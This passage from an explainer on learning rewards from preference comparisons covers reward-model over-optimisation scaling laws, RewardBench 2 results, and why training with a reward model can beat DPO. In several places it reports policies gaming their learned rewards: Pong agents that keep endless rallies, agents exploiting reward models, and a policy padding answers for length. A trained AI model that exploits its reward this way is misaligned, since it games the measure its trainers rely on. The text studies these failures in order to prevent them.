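| Seaquest and Qbert | By the program | Close in the end, but slower |
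| Space Invaders and Breakout | By the program | Never as good |
| Qbert | 5,500, by people | Never got past the first level |
| Enduro | 5,500, by people | Better |

Human comparisons were usually slightly less useful than the program's. The human work took between 30 minutes and 5 hours per task and covered less than 1% of what the agent did.

The cases where the learned reward won are instructive. Enduro is a driving game in which the agent has to overtake other cars, and an agent that drives at random seldom manages it. People preferred clips in which the car made any progress toward overtaking, so the agent got useful feedback long before it scored. The true reward defines what the trainer wants, but it isn't always the easiest signal to learn from. (Another algorithm did about as well on Enduro with the true reward, so the advantage was partly over a learner that explored badly.)

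Christiano and colleagues also tried fitting the reward model to each clip's exact total reward instead of to comparisons. On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better, probably because the rewards varied so much in size that they were hard to predict. On the Atari games, neither was consistently better. Scaling the scores differently might have changed the robot result, so it is stronger evidence against this way of using scores than against scores in general.

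Training went badly wrong in one variation, where the program made its comparisons only at the start. The reward model was trained only on a beginner's clumsy behaviour and learned only part of the true reward. In Pong, a table-tennis game, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and kept up the same rally indefinitely. The early comparisons had probably included no such rallies, so the reward model had not learned to penalise them. A follow-up by Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, added recordings of expert play. Its agents reached superhuman scores in two of nine games without using the game's reward, but some agents still exploited the reward model.

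### How true quality rises and then falls

For language models there is no game score to hide. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, got around this by appointing a stand-in for the truth:

1. They took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work and treated its scores as the true reward. They called it the gold reward model.
2. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher.
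3. The researchers fitted smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to these comparisons.
4. They optimised a policy against one of the smaller models and tracked its score under the gold model.

The smaller model's score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell. Researchers call this over-optimisation. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

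The curves turned out to be regular. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one, a measure of how far the policy has moved. For best-of-n sampling, where the model writes n responses and the reward model picks one, the gain in gold score is

d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning it is

d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants fitted to each reward model. Roughly, α sets how fast true quality improves at first and β how soon the reward model's errors catch up.

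If α is 1 and β is 0.2 in the best-of-n formula, picking the best of 4 responses improves the gold score by 0.67, the best of 1,000 by 1.25, and the best of 60,000 by only 1.16. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted the results at 60,000. In the formula for reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at 37% of the distance d at which the gain returns to zero. The learned reward is still rising at that point, so it can't be used to locate the peak.

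Random error in the reward model can't explain the fall. If the model's scores equal true quality plus independent noise of the same variance, and both are normally distributed, then on average half of any gain in the score is real, so the policy keeps improving, though by less than its score suggests. True quality falls only when the relation between score and quality shifts as the policy changes. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Gao and colleagues think errors of this kind, on responses unlike the training data, cause most of the decline.

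Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the decline came later and the peak was higher. More comparisons also helped, but less predictably. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the study found no explicit law for the amount of data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did hardly better than chance. That threshold is probably higher with noisy human labels, since the gold model's labels were always consistent. Using four times as much data made a substantial difference, but training on the same data four times had no effect.

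A KL penalty kept the policy from moving as far from its starting point, but at any given distance the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, so stopping training earlier would have worked equally well. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. In a precaution similar to stopping early, DeepSeek used learned rewards only near the end of training.

The gold model limits the whole experiment because it is also a learned reward, from the same family as the models under test. If both give higher scores to the same flaw, such as a confident tone, the experiment records an improvement. The experiment therefore measures the gap between the learned reward and the gold model, but not the gap between the gold model and people's judgments.

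### Whether a more accurate reward model trains a better policy

A trainer choosing a reward model usually looks at its accuracy, the share of test cases in which it picks the right response. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) had 113 reward models pick the best of 16 responses to questions from several standard tests. The models' accuracy on the RewardBench 2 benchmark correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the responses they picked.

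In PPO training, the relation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of the resulting policy mostly disappeared. Seventeen of the reward models were used to train the same starting model, which averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before training. Very poor reward models gave poor results, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced policies with about the same task average, around 60.

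The exceptions were reward models that scored well on the benchmark but trained poor policies. They were built from a different model than the policy, or were trained on comparisons from different prompts than PPO used. A Llama-based reward model trained a Tülu policy poorly, even though both derive from the same base model. This fits the success of NVIDIA's reward model, which was built from the same Llama model it later trained. Malik and colleagues advise trainers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model instead of downloading that reward model.

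Using a reward model to pick the best of 16 responses moves the policy only a short way (a KL divergence of about 1.8), and every candidate is sampled from the starting model. PPO, by contrast, keeps moving the policy, so the outcome depends on how the reward model scores responses that no benchmark contains.

Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores. If one reward model scores three responses 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, and another scores them 0, 0.5 and 1, both in the correct order, the two models are equally accurate. But an ordinary policy gradient is proportional to the gaps, so the first model gives a gradient 50 times weaker. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that when a reward model gives the starting policy's responses nearly equal scores, true quality improves slowly, however accurate the model is. It also proves that the best reward model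 for one policy may not be the best for another, since a model's scores can vary a lot across one policy's responses and hardly at all across another's. Dividing the scores by their standard deviation within a group of responses to the same prompt, as GRPO does, should remove much of this problem, but it also removes the information in the size of the gaps.

A reward model can have weaknesses that its accuracy doesn't reflect, and these can determine how well the trained policy performs. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes training one policy with reward models of different sizes. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy raised its score mainly by writing longer answers. With a 72-billion-parameter model, answer length stayed much more stable and the policy did best on Arena-Hard. Scores on the original RewardBench were a useful guide but did not always predict which reward model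 would train the better policy.

The sharpest reversal comes from creative writing, where the more accurate judges usually trained the worse policies. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained two kinds of judge model to compare stories, one that reasons in writing before its verdict and one that gives only the verdict. As in the 2022 study, a larger model, here with 32 billion parameters, supplied the "gold" verdicts. At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the larger model more often than the verdict-only judges did. Yet policies trained on the verdict-only judges' preferences reached the higher peak score in seven of eight matched settings. One reasoning judge's accuracy rose from 79.2% after 250 steps of its own training to 82.3% after 300, but the earlier version trained the better policy.

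It is doubtful how much of this reflects good writing. The gold model also gives only verdicts and belongs to the same Qwen family, so it may favor the same kinds of stories as the verdict-only judges. When Raychev and colleagues had a different judge model compare 80 pairs of stories, it preferred those from the verdict-only side 42 times, close to an even split. In one of the settings where that side won, 94% of its stories began with the same line. The experiment is better evidence that a judge's accuracy on a fixed set of stories is a poor guide to training than that judges should stop reasoning.

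### The same comparisons with and without a reward model

DPO and similar methods train no separate reward model, but they have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that quality, as measured by GPT-4's preferences, rose and then fell with these methods too. The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well. In these methods, the policy's own probabilities act as the reward, and they too are wrong about responses that nobody compared.

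Methods that train on fresh responses scored by a reward model have mostly beaten methods that use only a fixed set of preference comparisons. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) cites 2024 studies by Tajwar, Xu, Song, Tang and their respective colleagues that found this advantage. The lead is not always large. In the *RewardBench 2* experiments, a DPO model trained on the same preference data averaged 60.3, and PPO with most of the good reward models only matched that score. PPO with the best reward model did better, but Malik and colleagues picked the best PPO checkpoint over a range of settings, which favours PPO.

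It is odd that training with a reward model ever works better than training directly on people's comparisons. The reward model is trained only on those comparisons, so it can't contain more information about people's preferences than they do. The responses that the policy writes during training add none, because only the reward model scores them. Swamy and colleagues prove that the two methods produce the same policy under ideal conditions, where the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same set of rewards and training finds the exact optimum. This holds however few comparisons there are.

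They then built an experiment as close to these conditions as they could. The task was summarising Reddit posts. The reward model and the policy started from the same language model and learned from the same comparisons. To rule out differences between PPO and DPO, they used DPO for both routes:

- In the direct version, the policy trained on the human comparisons.
- In the version with a reward model, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model picked the best and the worst, and the policy trained on that pair.

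Training with a reward model beat direct training by 10 to 12 percentage points, with GPT-4o as the judge, and the gap stayed about the same when the researchers used less human data. The reward model could also be used to improve a policy that had already been through direct training, without new human judgments. Since the theory predicts no gap, one of its assumptions must fail in practice. Researchers have mainly suspected three causes: the fresh samples, the relative ease of judging, and models that are too limited for the task.

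### Fresh samples without fresh judgments

Training on the policy's own current responses might help even if they add no new information about what people prefer. DPO can raise the probability of responses outside its training data. A trainer who samples from the policy will come across those responses, and the reward model can give them low scores. Song and colleagues, whose work Swamy and colleagues discuss, prove a version of this argument, showing that methods that never sample from the policy need comparisons covering a wider range of responses to keep the policy near the starting model.

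Swamy and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole gap. Adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO, measured on fresh samples, narrows the gap without closing it. They also nearly tripled the number of posts for which the policy wrote summaries for the reward model to judge, but the results barely improved. If fresh samples were valuable in themselves, adding more should have made a larger difference.

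One of their other results fits the fresh-sample explanation better than they suggest. In this test, GPT-4o chose the winners in all the training comparisons, which were between summaries by the starting model. Having the reward model judge new summaries by the same model now gave no advantage over direct training, but a round of training on summaries by the improved policy still did. So the reward model helped only when it judged responses the data had not covered. The test isn't conclusive, because GPT-4o was also the final judge and its labels therefore gave direct training a better start than usual.

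### When judging is easier than writing

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that the rule for recognising a good response is often much simpler than the rule for writing one. In a maze, for example, a model can judge a route just by checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, and it can learn to do this from a modest number of examples. A policy that walks the maze has to know the right direction at every junction, so it needs examples that cover them all. DPO tries to learn these directions from the comparisons. A reward model learns the simpler rule, and reinforcement learning then uses it to work out the directions, with as much computation as that takes but no more human data.

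If this explanation is right, the reward model's advantage should vanish where judging is no simpler than writing. They tested this in two ways. In the first test, the model had to summarise each post in two words, so there was little to plan. In the second, the reward was the overlap in wording between the model's summary and one particular human summary. To judge by that standard, a model must in effect be able to produce the human summary, so judging is no simpler than writing. The extra round with a reward model added at most about one percentage point in the first test and nothing in the second. The policy still had room to improve in the second test, because a further pass of ordinary DPO raised its score slightly.

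The risky prediction held, which is the best evidence for any of the explanations. But both tasks are unusual, and two-word summaries also leave the policy less room to drift from its data. In this study, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best summaries about as well as a large one, as expected if judging is simple. That is in some tension with the 2022 gold-model experiments and the work on creative writing, which both found that larger reward models train better policies. Perhaps a simple rule is enough to choose among ordinary responses, but a larger model is needed when long training pushes the policy to exploit the reward model's errors.

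DPO's difficulties may also come from the form of its reward. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares ordinary reward models with the rewards implied by a language model's probabilities, which are what DPO trains. The two can share their data, loss and starting model and differ only in how they compute the reward. The implied rewards were worse at judging unfamiliar responses, and the paper traces this, in both theory and experiments, to a heavier reliance on the particular words in a response. A good answer in unfamiliar wording may therefore get a low reward. If so, DPO's weakness could appear even on a task where judging is as hard as writing.

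### When one of the models is too weak

The equivalence proof also assumes that both networks can represent what they have to learn. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) analyzes what happens when they can't, given unlimited comparisons and perfect training.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model can't |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can represent the ideal policy | Both routes equally good | DPO at least as good |
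| Policy can't | Reward model at least as good | Either can win |

A reward model helps in the bottom left cell, where the policy can't be ideal but the reward is correct. Training can then search for the best achievable policy under that reward. DPO searches for the policy whose probabilities best predict the comparisons, which may be a different one, and collecting fresh comparisons during training doesn't always fix this. In the top right cell, a poor reward model loses information that DPO would have used.

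Small experiments by Shi and colleagues with GPT-2, an early language model, matched the table. The reward-based route did better when they froze half of the policy's layers and supplied the correct reward, while DPO did better when they left the policy unfrozen and trained only the last part of the reward model. They suggest that a weak reward model also partly explains why DPO beat PPO in the 2023 experiments that introduced DPO.

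With limited data, even adequate models can differ in accuracy. Suppose a reward depends on only 10 of 1,000 possible features of a response. A reward-learning method that exploits this has an error proportional to 10 × ln 1,000, or about 69, divided by the number of comparisons. Shi and colleagues construct a two-token task in which DPO's error is proportional to the full 1,000 divided by that number, so DPO needs about 14 times as much data. This happens because a policy must choose its first token according to everything that might follow, which mixes the few relevant features with the rest. The calculation somewhat overstates the advantage of reward models, since the method that achieves the lower error is impractical to compute. The error bound for a practical version shrinks more slowly as data increase, and with a million comparisons it would be looser than DPO's. In the GPT-2 experiments,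 though, an ordinary reward model trained on between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons predicted preferences better than DPO's implied reward, especially when data were scarce.

These explanations partly overlap. In the maze, a policy needs a larger network and more data than a judge does, so the policy will fall short first. Fresh samples matter because they let a judge that has learned the rule correct a policy that hasn't. For short outputs, or when the only available reward model is poor or comes from an unrelated model, there is little reason to expect training with a reward model and fresh samples to beat DPO.

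### When a trainer needs fresh comparisons

A learned reward can stand in for the true one as long as the policy's responses resemble those that people compared. In practice, this means building the reward model from the same model as the policy, using comparisons on the same kind of prompt, and keeping the training run short. *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses a learned reward for open-ended questions whose answers no program can check. Its developers chose reinforcement learning against a public reward model over DPO. They used 75,815 prompts from a preference dataset but ignored the human preferences that came with them. They also deducted reward for length, which protects against one error they could anticipate.

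Such deductions don't protect against errors that nobody has anticipated, and fresh samples are not enough to correct them. If the reward model wrongly gives endless rallies a high reward, it will do so in every new sample. Only new judgments, from people or another source that doesn't share the error, can correct it. Christiano and colleagues concluded from the Pong agents that trainers should keep collecting human feedback throughout training.

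Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their formula. Suppose the trainer divides the distance d into k equal stages and, before each one, refits the reward model to comparisons of the current policy's responses. The gold score then rises by an extra

β · d · log k

By the paper's formula, refitting the reward model in four stages would give 2.4 times the gain that a single reward model gives at its peak, for the same distance from the starting policy. The paper does not test this, and the estimate assumes that each refitted model is as accurate near its new policy as the first was near the starting one. The formula must also fail for very short stages, because otherwise endless refitting would produce endless improvement.

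New comparisons are most useful where the reward model is likely to be wrong, but those cases are hard to find. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models at once and asked people to compare the clips on which the models disagreed most. This method, a rough version of the preference-to-reward interface, did worse on some tasks than choosing clips at random. Reward models trained on the same comparisons can also make the same mistake, and because they then agree, the method is unlikely to select the clips that would reveal it.

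A trainer can check whether the learned reward still works by having people compare the current policy's responses with those of the best earlier checkpoint. With 400 comparisons, the win rate has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, small enough to detect a fall to 45%. At the 17 cents per label that Bansal and colleagues paid, those comparisons would cost $68. Detecting a fall to 48% would take about 2,500 comparisons, or $425. If the learned reward is still rising but people have begun to prefer the earlier checkpoint, the trainer should go back to that checkpoint and collect new comparisons before training further.
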